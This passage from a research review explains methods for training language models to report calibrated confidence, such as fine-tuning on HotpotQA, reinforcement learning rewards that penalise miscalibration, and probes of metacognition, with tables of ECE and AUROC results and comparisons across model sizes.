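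Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. They tested them on other HotpotQA questions and on four unfamiliar sets covering arithmetic, trivia, common sense and misconceptions. Each cell gives the result before and after training, with the unfamiliar sets averaged:

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
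| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480, 0.041 | 0.226, 0.125 | 0.688, 0.738 | 0.568, 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631, 0.421 | 0.315, 0.254 | 0.686, 0.718 | 0.598, 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677, 0.103 | 0.380, 0.210 | 0.520, 0.791 | 0.522, 0.654 |

Both measures improved for all three models, including on the unfamiliar sets. But the same training improved Qwen2.5 7B's calibration much less than that of the other two, even though the models are close in size.

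The improvement also carried over to confidence stated in words. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the untrained model.

### Rewarding accurate confidence in reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A reward for correct answers alone does little for confidence. One alternative that Wang and colleagues tested adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

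reward = y − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

This training works slowly if the model almost never states low confidence, because the model can learn only from the replies it tries. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model states one confidence value with probability 1 − ε, the total push on its preferences among the values is at most 2ε. A model that states the same value 99% of the time therefore gets a push of at most 0.02, even if that value is badly wrong.

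To fix this, they add a preliminary stage that trains the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 replies to each question and set the target for each reply halfway between the share of replies that were right and that reply's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% were right, a right reply gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. They then train on equal numbers of replies for each target value. The model learns the confidence targets from all these replies, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

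These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics:

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | General questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the added training | 59.3%, 0.344, 0.719 | 45.4%, 0.469, 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.2%, 0.315, 0.732 | 43.9%, 0.515, 0.642 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 65.3%, 0.145, 0.824 | 44.0%, 0.312, 0.694 |
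| Preliminary stage, then the same reward | 67.2%, 0.086, 0.863 | 45.7%, 0.182, 0.713 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its confidence worse on general questions. The full method improved both measures on both kinds of question, but AUROC rose more on mathematics (0.144) than on general questions (0.056).

### Why trained confidence transfers only partly

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models, mostly of 3B to 9B parameters, to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. They trained each model separately on science, medical and arithmetic questions, and kept some topics back for testing.

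Yax and colleagues added a small component that calculated confidence from the model's internal activations, so the trained models didn't state it in text. The correlation with accuracy rose from 0.04 for the stated confidence before training to 0.73 for the calculated confidence after training. Part of this increase may come from using activations instead of text.

They then compared the trained confidence with two properties of each answer. One was accuracy, measured as the model's probability for the correct option. The other was consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong:

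consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88.

On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the models' confidence after training followed accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the same model's confidence followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81), and it was often highly confident when it kept choosing the same wrong option.

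When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their stated confidence also followed the consistency of their answers. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learn how well they do on familiar kinds of question, which helps only with similar questions. They conclude that the models also learn to report how strongly they favour an answer, which works on any subject but misses errors the models make consistently.

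This could explain why trained confidence improves less on unfamiliar questions in the other studies. It remains untested for stated confidence, for models that reason before answering, and for much larger models.

### How much size can reasoning and training replace?

In Qwen3, reasoning can make up for a large difference in size. The 1.7B model with reasoning mode almost matches the 32B model without it in accuracy (69.5% vs. 69.7%), ECE (0.249 vs. 0.228) and AUROC (0.686 vs. 0.689). The missing replies may make the smaller model look better than it is, and it writes much more text for each answer. Below some size, reasoning may not help with error detection at all, since the 0.6B model's AUROC stayed near chance.

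Large models benefit from reasoning too. When both models use it, Qwen3-4B detects its errors as well as Qwen3-235B, with an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.778. But Qwen3-235B gets 88.0% of the questions right, compared with 76.6% for Qwen3-4B, and its ECE is 0.025, compared with 0.165. A small reasoning model may be good enough to decide which answers to check, but more of its answers will be wrong.

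The best evidence that training can replace size comes from Li and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate GPT-4o's answers and compared its ratings with GPT-4o's own. Both models rated the same answers, so differences in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison. Averaged over five question sets, the 8B model had an ECE of 0.097, against 0.164 for GPT-4o. Its AUROC was 0.628, against 0.595, but most of that gain came from one set of common-sense questions.

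GPT-4o had no comparable training, so the test doesn't show that size stops mattering once both models are trained. None of these training studies applied the same method to a full range of sizes within one family. Training also can't supply missing knowledge. If a small model keeps giving the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar question, confidence based on consistency will be high, whereas a larger model may answer correctly.
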